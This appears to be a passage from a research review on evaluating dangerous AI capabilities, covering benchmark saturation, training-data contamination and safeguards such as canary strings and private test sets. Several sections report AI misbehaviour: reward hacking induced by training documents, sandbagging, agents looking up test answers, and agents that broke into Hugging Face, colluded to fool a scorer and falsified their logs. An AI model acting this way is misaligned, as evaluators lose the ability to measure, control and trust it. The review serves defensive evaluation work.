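Any detector for a future ability has to work on models stronger than those used to set it up. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how several methods perform under this condition. The researchers wanted to know whether a test can still separate models by how they solve the problems once they all get full marks.

They reconstructed the situation from past releases. For each half-year, they took the models of the preceding half-year as references and kept only the problems that the three best references had all solved. Each method received the correct solutions to these easy problems, plus the known abilities of the references. It then had to predict how well each new model would do on harder problems, on a scale that accounts for their difficulty. Guessing that every new model was as good as the average reference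 gave a mean squared error of 1.37. The methods did as follows on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026:

| Method | Mean squared error | Effect of testing stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two solutions and judging which shows more ability | 0.26 | No clear change |
| Measuring features such as length and writing style | 0.86 | Error grew |
| Giving each solution a score on its own | 1.01 | Error grew |
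| Converting each solution into a numerical summary of its text | 1.01 | Error grew |

The three less accurate methods lost accuracy as the new models surpassed the best reference by wider margins. Scoring each solution on its own most closely resembles how Anthropic's experts rated a model's help from 0 to 4, though the judges here were language models and the problems had known answers. Asking a judge to compare a model's work with an earlier model's may be safer than asking for an absolute rating.

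Comparison failed badly, however, on the first widely available models that reason at length before answering, which developers released in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. The typical error for three ordinary models from the same period was about half a unit, so the method could cope with models that had improved in familiar ways. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges roughly halved the squared error for the reasoning models, from 6.20 to 3.37, but it remained far higher than for the ordinary models.

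The method's accuracy also varied by subject. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple average in four of ten past comparisons. It did consistently well in coding and cybersecurity, but those comparisons began only in late 2025, after reasoning models had arrived. The stronger record in cybersecurity therefore comes from an easier period, with no comparable change in the models.

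## What leaked test material does to later scores

Keeping a detector unchanged lets evaluators check its warnings against later models, but it also gives the detector's questions and solutions years to get into training data.

Ordinary benchmarks can be contaminated too, but much of their use comes soon after publication, when researchers compare existing models. A test for an ability that no model has yet will give its most important result on a future model, so it has to stay out of every training set until then. If each new generation of models had an independent 10% chance of being trained on the test material, the test would have only a 35% chance of staying out of the training data for ten generations.

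A leak of hint-graded data would do more damage than most leaks because the data contains a correct solution split into steps. Each prompt repeats all the earlier hints, so the data also contains many copies of that solution. In the voting puzzle, with four levels of hints and 100 attempts at each, the logs contain 400 copies of the first hint and 100 of the last. They also contain the models' successful attempts, which are further solutions in different words.

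### What can leak

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways tests reach training data: files copied from a benchmark's public repository, blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions, question-and-answer collections for fine-tuning, and developers who deliberately include the tests to get a better score.

A question leaked without its solution does the least direct harm, though a model may later recognise it. But developers often have a strong model answer the questions they collect, and then the training data contains a solution too.

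Reworded and translated questions are harder to spot. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a search for 30 benchmarks in data that the company was considering for training. The search found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a competition mathematics benchmark. Several matches were Chinese translations, and some of those asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator (11 instead of 3/8). The two versions share almost no text, but anyone who learns to solve one can solve the other.

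The same search found questions from Humanity's Last Exam inside longer problems, with the exam answer as an intermediate step. It also found prompts for training agents that copied tasks almost word for word from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. NVIDIA removed all this material before training, so these cases show what leaks look like but not how much they raise scores.

Searches for exact overlap give more reassuring results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares the training data with 208 benchmarks. No more than 0.026% of the documents in any dataset matched, but according to the report, the search can't find paraphrases or translations. The figure is also a share of documents, so it doesn't show what share of test questions leaked. In a collection of 100 million documents, 0.026% is 26,000, enough to cover many whole tests.

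Public discussion of a test can also end up in training data. Papers, news articles and forum posts describe what the test looks for, how graders mark it and what a dangerous model would do. Even if they contain no answers, a model trained on them may recognise the test or behave differently in it.

### Recall that passes for ability

The simplest effect of a leak is a false alarm, in which a model recalls an answer and the detector counts it as an ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how much some recent models can recall. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in their original order and with the correct answers. One program it recited reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

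ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the reference solutions. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K with the final answers, and in at least one case with the worked solutions too. *Hinted Scaling Laws* cut these same GSM8K worked solutions into hints. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K, so heavy contamination is not inevitable.

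When the researchers marked every recited item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last. That fall doesn't measure how much the leaks inflated the score, because a model may be able to solve a problem it can also recite. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the problems it had recited and 86% of the rest. This small gap doesn't show that memorisation had little effect, because the search counted only word-for-word matches, and the rest may include problems that ERNIE had memorised less exactly.

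Whether a memory raises a score also depends on how the test marks answers. *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately leaked questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science test, into models' training data. The scoring software compares how likely the model finds the text of each option as a continuation of the question, so the model doesn't write an answer. Leaking questions with the full text of the correct option raised scores, but leaking them with only its letter did not. Rewording the questions didn't expose the full-text leak, because the memorised answer appears in both versions.

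Tests that require a long written solution are harder to pass from memory. Researchers at Stanford, EleutherAI and other organisations trained dozens of small models from scratch for *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). Each model's training text included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models trained on up to about ten copies scored close to those trained on none, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning how to solve such problems.

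To recite a solution, a model has to stay on track at every token. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the probability that it recites all T tokens as

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

E is the part of the model's prediction error that remains at every token. A is the extra error at the start, and α sets how quickly this extra error shrinks as the model gets further into the solution.

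In a hypothetical case where E is 0.01 and A is 0, the model recites a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 1,000-token one about 0.005% of the time. In another, where E is 0, A is 1 and α is 1.5, the figures are 17% and 14%, so the extra length makes little difference. An earlier version of the study, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, described longer solutions as exponentially harder to memorise. That is true of the first case, but heavily contaminated models behaved more like the second. Long solutions therefore offer little protection against memorisation when the training data contains many copies of them.

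Scores also depended on temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because a single unlikely token can disrupt the recitation of memorized text.

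Further training on fresh text weakened the models' memorization of the test. When the researchers trained for up to 16 times as long without adding copies of the test, clean models got better at predicting the solutions and heavily contaminated ones got worse. This suggests that the effect of a leak early in a long training run may fade, while the effect of one in the last stages has less time to fade.

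The number of copies needed doesn't carry over to the largest models. The biggest model in the study had 344 million parameters, and 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its training text. In a training set of 30 trillion tokens, the same share would be 600 billion tokens, far more than any accidental leak. But larger models in the study gained more from the same number of copies, and ERNIE's recitations show that a much larger model can memorise whole tests.

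A model that only sometimes recalls a leaked solution can still pass a test that counts the best of several attempts, as RepliBench does. If it recites the solution one time in ten, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

A higher false-alarm rate mostly reduces the value of positive results. If a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the prior probability that the model has the ability is 10%, a positive result raises that probability to 67%. If a leak pushes the false-alarm rate up to 30%, a positive result raises it only to 25%. A negative result remains almost as informative as before. A model that fails even after seeing the answers probably can't do the task, but this inference holds only if the leaked material didn't mislead the model or cause it to hold back.

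### Variants that raise scores on other questions

Leaks can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for what they call semantic duplicates. These are training examples that share little wording with a test question but would teach a model to solve it. The search covered 1% of the text used in the first stage of training and everything used afterwards.

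Researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming site CodeForces. The filters that developers normally use would have removed few of these duplicates. MBPP's exercises are so basic (flattening a nested list, for instance) that ordinary code will often contain the same task, which makes the MBPP result less surprising.

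Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half without duplicates as on the half with them. Training on text that was only similar to the questions had little effect. The researchers call the gain on the half without duplicates "shallow generalization" because scores on a second reasoning test, TrueDetective, stayed flat. But Olmo 3 did little better than chance on TrueDetective before the fine-tuning, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

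The effect varied between tests. For logic puzzles, exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half by 6.5 percentage points, while reworded puzzles barely helped and one kind lowered accuracy. For MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the questions the model had seen and 2 on the unseen half, while rewritten questions added 9 and 7. Exact copies may be easier to memorise, and variants may teach more about the type of problem.

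A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question, and they matched this rate for MuSR by mixing 500 duplicates, four for each of 125 questions, with 9,500 ordinary examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of the questions than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

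The rate may be too high for a dangerous capability test, because it comes from common programming exercises. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. A specialised virology test would probably have fewer accidental variants than MBPP, at least until someone published it and others imitated it.

If the effect occurs in such a test, keeping half the questions secret won't fully protect it, because publishing sample questions could raise later scores on the private ones. Evaluators who saw a model do equally well on both sets might then wrongly conclude that the leak made no difference.

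### Recognising the test

A model that remembers no answers may still recognise a test, or suspect that it is in one, and act differently. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs of biology tasks by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model often referred to a "grader" even when there wasn't one, and spent much of its effort guessing what the task writer wanted. Training on tasks that a program marks could teach this habit even if no tests had leaked.

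Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows stronger signs of a leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by R40 Research in which K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules from Terminal-Bench in 23% of its attempts, as if they were part of its instructions, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a smaller repeat, K3.1 Pro appeared to state such rules on 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on 1 of 63.

Some of these statements could be good guesses. In a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but it could have learned them from textbooks, which give standard ranges for those voices. The audit's other finding is harder to explain as guessing. When the auditors edited a task so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules, the model kept following the old rule, so remembering a test can lower a score as well as raise it.

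The same paper reports an experiment that slightly changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the changed versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity with the originals may explain much of the fall, but some of the changes may have made the tasks harder.

The worst outcome for a safety test is that a model recognises it and sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms. Some models in RepliBench refused to continue once they recognised the simulation, though nothing suggests that a leak was responsible. None of the studies described here measured whether leaks make sandbagging more common.

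### Material that teaches what the test looks for

Sometimes leaked test material makes a model more capable, and the higher score is correct. In the Olmo 3 experiments, training on rewritten MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%. The model had probably become better at writing short programs. If a leaked solution to a dangerous task taught a model a method that worked on other dangerous tasks, an alarm would be justified, and the leak would have helped create the danger.

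Recall can also be dangerous in itself. A model that has memorised a working weapons protocol can help someone who wants that protocol, even if the model doesn't understand it. If a detector fires because the model recited the protocol, the result overstates the model's wider ability but still identifies a real danger. The memorised answer to a harmless proxy task is of no use to an attacker, so recall there produces only a false alarm.

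Training documents can change a model's behaviour even if they contain no examples of that behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments on this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of documents that resembled ordinary training text. One described a fictional Claude that reward hacks whenever it can, and the other described a Claude that never does. Neither collection included examples of reward hacking.

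The researchers trained several base models on one collection or the other, then gave the models tasks with some temptation to cheat, such as writing a persuasive phone review that emphasised the product's strengths. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first collection and fell to 3.5% after the second. In a version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first and fell to 2.9% after the second. The two collections used terms related to reward hacking about equally often, so the difference probably came from their claims about Claude rather than their vocabulary. One model, however, did not hack more after training on descriptions of Claude reward hacking.

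More serious behaviour was rare. In one test, a model could cheat on programming problems by overwriting the code that graded it. After brief training on how to format its answers, Haiku tried this in 0.02% of cases without the documents and 0.09% with the pro-hacking collection. More realistic further training reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero. Smaller effects, such as agreeing more often with a user's political views, persisted after some kinds of further training but not others.

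Hu and colleagues stress that they used an unusually large amount of text. The pro-hacking collection contained 150 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times at the end of their initial training. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, but even that is far more text on one subject, in one block, than articles about a safety test would normally provide. The training also made the models somewhat less capable.

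The experiment also tested the models' conduct rather than their ability. The models could already write a misleading review, and the documents made them more likely to do it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about tests of whether a model would misbehave than about tests of whether it could design a weapon.

An effective altruism forum post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, argues from this research that publishing descriptions of how AI could cause harm may make autonomous systems more likely to act them out. The experiment supports that possibility but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be with ordinary amounts of text. It also suggests that text can have the opposite effect, since documents about a well-behaved Claude usually reduced the behaviour.

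### A leak as an unrecorded hint

A hint level describes only what is in the prompt. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications, and in its "zero-day" setting the evaluators withhold the published description of the flaw. But as Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) note in *Abliterated, but Better?*, the model may still have seen the flaw in training. CyberGym has the same limitation, because a model trained on the public repairs may remember at level 0 what the prompt is supposed to reveal only at level 3.

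One run by Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a task to calculate the radioactivity of a food sample, shows how such a memory can work. The model considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to apply it, but left it out on the mistaken grounds that its instructions forbade it. Its answer fell within the hidden test's accepted range. The model behaved as if it had received a hint, although the evaluators had recorded none.

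None of these studies connects leaks to scaling laws for hints, so the following is an inference from combining them. If a leak helps as much as a hint of level h, a test labelled H = 0 is really a test at H = h.

With the invented coefficients used earlier, a leak equivalent to H = 1/3 would raise the score of a model trained with 10^22 FLOPs from 1.8% to 12%, the same score as a model trained without the leak on ten times the compute. A detector that fires at 10% would therefore fire one tenfold increase in compute too early.

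The effect of a leak on a forecast depends on which models were trained on the leaked material. If the leak helps every model equally, the evaluator would still estimate the benefit of extra compute correctly, but would think each level of unaided ability requires only a tenth of the compute it really does. The error is worse if only the newer models were trained on the leaked material. Suppose a clean model trained with 10^21 FLOPs scores 0.25% and a contaminated one trained with 10^22 scores 12%. An evaluator who attributed the whole rise to scale would predict a score of 88% at 10^23, but a clean model trained with that much compute would score 12%.

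Recorded hints can also overlap with the leaked material. If the 10^22 model has memorized the first third of the solution and the evaluator supplies that same third as a hint, the hint adds nothing and the model scores 12% with or without it. The evaluator might conclude that hints don't help this model. A score that doesn't rise with a hint could be a sign of contamination, but a badly written hint would produce the same result.

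A leak differs from a hint in several ways. No single value of h describes a leak. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, accuracy rose steadily as masking revealed more words scattered through the solution, but with truncation it changed little until the model had seen most of the solution. A blog post that quotes a few key phrases might therefore help more than one that gives the opening steps in full. Leaks also affect some questions and not others, so an average over a whole test may not describe any of them. Evaluators remove the final answer from their hints, but a leak may include it, and a model that remembers the answer can succeed at every hint level without being able to do the work.

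The prompt is also available to the model on every attempt, but the model may recall leaked material on only some of them. If the 10^22 model recalled the leaked third on half its attempts, it would score about 7% instead of 12%.

Most importantly, a partial hint may trigger the model's memory of a solution. In the invented example where length made little difference, a model recites a 1,000-token solution from the beginning 14% of the time. If a hint supplies the first 100 tokens, the same formula gives an 87% chance of reciting the rest, because most of the model's errors come at the start. An evaluator would see a model that needs only a tenth of the solution to succeed and might conclude that it is close to succeeding alone.

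Contamination can therefore distort hinted scores more than unhinted ones, and forecasts for weak models rely mostly on hinted scores. Rewording the hints might avoid triggering word-for-word recall, but it would not help if the model has memorised the answer itself.

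## Keeping test material out of later training data

Each safeguard blocks only some of the routes by which test material can leak into training data, and several depend on the cooperation of the next model's developer.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that evaluators put in the files of a test. It should appear nowhere else, so developers can search their training data for it and drop any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, introduced the practice. Many later tests use strings made by adding to BIG-bench's, according to the essay *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. Developers who filter for the original string therefore also remove these later tests, including ones they don't know about.

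The string protects only text that contains it. Someone who translates a question or copies it into a forum post will usually leave the string out.

Developers have often failed to keep BIG-bench's canary string out of training data. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all reproduce it, as could two leading models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a check of an early version of GPT-4 on 19 BIG-bench tasks. The model reproduced large parts of the code for four of them, including one on simple arithmetic and one on social bias. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI had already found BIG-bench too compromised to use.

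The string has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10^38 possibilities, too many for a model to guess. A model that produces it without searching the web has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. That text may not have been the test, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation and inside the strings of other tests. Reproducing the string therefore shows that the developer did not remove every document containing it, but not that the model trained on the test questions. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have trained on the questions, because its copies may have lacked the string or it may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it. Reciting the code of a task, as GPT-4 did, is much stronger evidence that the test was in the training data.

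The case of Claude Opus 4.5 is puzzling because Anthropic says it dropped documents containing BIG-bench's string or one from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In some cases it also dropped whole collections of related documents. Anthropic found that oddly formatted copies of tests had slipped past its filters. A string broken by a stray space might slip past them too, but Anthropic hasn't said how BIG-bench's string got through.

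Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings and uses other methods to remove tests. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this lets in material that a canary would easily catch, such as tests Google didn't think to exclude and blog posts in which a model works through test problems. Its third example, a discussion among ornithologists of a test question about hummingbirds, is weak because they would be unlikely to add a canary string to their conversation.

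Orr replied that Gemini's filter looks for the test questions themselves, so it should catch both the hummingbird discussion and the blog posts, whether or not they contain a canary string. He considers this stronger than filtering on canaries and thinks it works well, though not perfectly. If the choice were his, he would use both methods.

His argument is convincing for tests that Google has, but many tests for dangerous abilities are private. If a page of a private test leaks with its canary string, a canary filter removes it, while a filter that searches for test questions can't find it because Google doesn't have the questions. The two filters miss different things, so there is a good case for using both, although the canary filter also removes some harmless pages that mention the string.

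Reference solutions, hints and transcripts each need the canary string too, because people may share them separately from the questions. Anthropic asks evaluators to attach canaries to models' responses as well as to the tests. But the string should stay out of the prompt, because a model that recognises it will identify the prompt as a test.

### Matching training text against known tests

Anthropic used two further filters for Opus 4.5. For short questions, it dropped documents containing at least five exact copies of a question with its answer, so a page with four would pass. For longer tasks, it compared every run of 20 consecutive tokens in a document with those in its tests, and dropped documents with more than 40% overlap. Changing every 20th token, or 5% of a task, can reduce the overlap from 100% to zero because it leaves no run intact.

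These filters missed some material from AIME, the mathematics competition. One question asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model made a mistake in its working and arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would make the sum 60,671, but it still gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic found that reworded questions, official solutions and answers written by models had stayed in the training data.

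Solutions are harder to filter than questions. A search for the question would find a prompt with a hint, because the prompt repeats the whole task, but it may miss a page that explains the method without quoting the question. To catch copied solutions, developers would need the reference solution, which is the part evaluators least want to share. In principle, evaluators could instead supply hashes, which are codes computed from short passages and hard to convert back into text. The developer would compute hashes of its training data in the same way and look for matches, but this would find only exact copies.

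Outsiders usually can't tell how well a developer has filtered test material out of its training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that developers should publish how much of each test their training data contains. It cites OpenAI, which reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Others later showed that the model solved all ten pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. Even a developer that reports honestly can cover only the tests it has and the copies its search can find.

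### Encryption and licences

Jacovi and colleagues recommend uploading a test in a password-protected archive and posting the password beside it. The password can be public because the archive only needs to keep out crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk). Compression without a password isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack files automatically. Websites that host datasets can also undo the protection by displaying the contents in an online viewer.

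Someone may still open the archive and repost its contents. To discourage this, Jacovi and colleagues suggest a licence that forbids distributing altered versions, including unencrypted ones. The licence won't stop anyone who ignores licences or describes a solution in different words. Jacovi and colleagues assume throughout that developers and evaluators want clean tests and aren't trying to cheat.

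GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had most of these protections. Its creators released it in a password-protected archive, included a canary string and asked people not to post the questions. Yet *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 35% of GPQA's main set, including the options and correct answers, as well as nearly all of HumanEval. The other three models in the study, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, reproduced none of GPQA. All four developers faced the same protections, so the difference probably comes from how they collected and filtered their data.

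Encrypting test material with a public password gives little protection against AI agents. Unlike a crawler, which doesn't follow instructions, an agent with a browser and a terminal can find the password and open the archive. For dangerous tasks, evaluators can put the solutions and hints in a separate archive and keep its password secret.

### Hidden answers, private tests and new tasks

Some evaluators publish their questions but keep the answers on a server that returns only a score. A developer can unintentionally defeat this protection by collecting the questions from the web and paying people to answer them. The servers are also expensive to run, and developers often don't use them. Jacovi and colleagues examined five datasets with such servers and found that, for each dataset, an average of 4.2 models had skipped the server and used practice questions with public answers instead.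 If people have to grade the answers, the host may have to pay for every evaluation, which would be a serious burden for a weapons scenario that needs experts.

A fully private test keeps the questions off the web, but the solutions may already be there if evaluators built the test from public material, as with hacking tests based on software flaws that companies have fixed. Jacovi and colleagues advise against using questions that appear online with their solutions. They also recommend recording the original context of each question, so that others can check whether that context gives away the answer.

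Newly written tasks are absent from the training data of models whose training has already ended, but later models may train on them once the tasks are public. Evaluators can also generate variants by changing the numbers or details, which protects against a memorised answer but not a memorised method. In the voting puzzle, changing the votes to seven for Ada and three for Ben changes the answer from 42 orders to 48, so a model that had memorised "42" would fail, but one that had memorised the trick of swapping the names would still solve every version. If the test is meant to show whether a model can find such a trick, one leaked hint that reveals it makes all the variants invalid.

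A specialist has to write any dangerous task that takes a different idea to solve, and checking the task requires a new reference solution, so evaluators can't produce such a task for every model release.

### Exposure through a company's interface

A private test stops being fully private when evaluators run it on another company's computers. Jacovi and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for models available only through an interface the developer controls. The first run gives the developer the questions, and it often can't tell that they belong to a test. The researchers recommended assuming that the developer will train on the questions unless it promises not to, and refusing to run the test until it makes that promise. A leak can also spread to other companies, because developers often train models on text written by other models. They treat any model trained on a contaminated model's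 output as contaminated too.

The largest providers now promise many of their customers not to train on their data. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since March 2023, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customers' content, though its *Service Specific Terms* have included an optional mode that allows it. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) ruled out using paying customers' prompts to improve its products, but allowed this for unpaid use and also let human reviewers read those prompts. Under a later version of Google's terms, API access counts as paid only if the project has an active billing account, so an evaluator could expose a private test by running it from a project without one.

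A company that promises not to train on test data may still keep a copy of it. OpenAI retains prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default, to monitor abuse. Approved customers can get zero data retention, but not for every feature. OpenAI's own tool for running evaluations is excluded and stores data until the customer deletes it. Even when a customer is approved for zero retention, OpenAI reserves the right to keep flagged content and have staff read it if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A test about pathogens or hacking is likely to set off the classifiers that flag content.

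These terms change often. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic first required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, then dropped the rule less than three months later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system, previewed in August 2026, that checks for patterns of misuse across many requests without giving staff access to the content. With such a system, fewer people could see a test. Outsiders still can't check whether a company keeps its promise not to train on the data, and a contract doesn't prevent theft or mistakes.

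Evaluators also have to consider every other service that may receive test data. If an agent under test sends data to an outside tool, the tool's operator sets the rules for keeping it. If a second company's model grades the answers, that company receives them and perhaps the reference solution.

Graded hints make this exposure much worse, because a run at the highest hint level sends most of the solution to the company hosting the model. Evaluators can avoid this by running the hinted versions only on their own machines, using models with public weights, and sending outside companies only the original task. But they then get no hinted results for the strongest models, which most developers keep on their own servers.

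### Answers found during a test

An agent can also find the answer while taking the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, calls this *solution contamination* and distinguishes it from contamination of training data. It can happen even with a test written after the model finished training, so filtering the training data can't prevent it.

CAISI searched the logs of its own evaluations and found models looking up answers online. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, each solved by finding a secret code, and many of the winning solutions are online. GPT-5 found the secret code or a walkthrough on the web during three attempts, and the older model o3 did so during one. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, o3 looked up the repaired version of the software in two of 498 tasks. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could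 install the software they needed.

Agents don't always need the internet to find test answers. CAISI discovered that someone had accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could open, and some agents had found it. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's tests, but attempts were much more common.

Cutting off internet access stops agents from looking up answers, but it also makes a task less realistic, a problem shared by the biology and hacking proxies discussed earlier. Evaluators can instead allow access to a short list of sites and read the logs afterwards. For tests with hints, they should keep the reference solution and unused hints off any machine the agent can reach.

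Agents may break out of a sealed test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They shared what they learned, looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some falsified small parts of their own logs, so reading the logs may not reveal every case of cheating.

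Checking beforehand that every task was solvable would have removed one of the causes. Evaluators should also treat the logs of such a run as test material, because they may contain answers and ways to fool the scorer that a later model could learn.

### The dispute over publication

Those who favour publishing tests argue that outsiders find mistakes the owners miss, and CAISI's experience supports them. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on web applications, that includes some private tasks. In several tasks, models satisfied the grader without exploiting the intended flaw. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but it overloaded the server with random data instead. The developers of the public version later closed several such loopholes and explained the changes, which CAISI plans to adopt.

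Publication also lets other developers run the same test and compare scores, and makes it harder for a company to describe a weak test as strong. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a test's errors in time. For example, OpenAI's impossible tasks in July came from ExploitGym, a benchmark with a public paper.

One argument for keeping a test for a dangerous ability secret is that it may have to stay out of training data for years. Another is that some questions are hazardous in themselves.

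Outside review is hard to reconcile with keeping test material private, because the material most useful to a reviewer is often the most dangerous to publish. A reviewer with only the questions can spot an ambiguous instruction or an unrealistic assumption. But the reviewer needs a correct answer to confirm that the grader accepts it, and needs to know the crucial idea to check whether a hint gives it away.

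As a compromise, evaluators can publish the method and a random sample of the questions. If they choose the sample themselves, they will tend to leave out their worst tasks. Suppose that 10 of a test's 100 tasks are broken. A random sample of ten has a 67% chance of including at least one of them, so reviewers would probably discover a problem, but they couldn't identify the broken tasks outside the sample. Publishing the sample may also raise later scores on the private questions, as the Olmo 3 experiments suggest. For the most dangerous tests, evaluators can keep the real solutions private and publish a complete example for a harmless proxy task, with its solution and hints, to show how they cut and grade the hints.

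Evaluators can instead share the whole test privately with a few developers, government institutes and independent reviewers. This lets experts check every task, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If ten organisations each have a 2% chance per year of leaking the test, and these chances are independent, the test has only a 55% chance of staying private for three years. Most reviewers don't need the whole test, so evaluators could give all of them the questions and grading rules but show the solutions and hints to only one or two, preferably on the evaluators' own computers. They could also put a different canary string in each copy so that they can trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

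The most protective option is to keep a reserve set of tasks that evaluators don't run on any model until they need it. They might use it when a model passes the regular test, to check whether the model has the ability or has memorised the answers. A much lower score on the reserve set would suggest contamination.

This comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Evaluators can write all the tasks together and assign them to the two sets at random, since they can't check difficulty by trying out the reserve tasks on models. They also need many tasks. With 20 in each set, a model that succeeds on about half would often show a difference of 20 or 30 percentage points by chance. Keeping 95% of chance differences within 10 points either way takes about 200 tasks in each set. Few tests for dangerous abilities have that many, so a reserve will usually reveal only severe contamination.

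A reserve set can also contain broken tasks that nobody has noticed. Human testers and reference solutions can reveal these without exposing the tasks to a model, so evaluators need the solutions from the start and can store them offline. They can write the hints later, when they need them. Running a reserve task with hints through a company's interface gives the company part of the solution, so evaluators should then replace the task.
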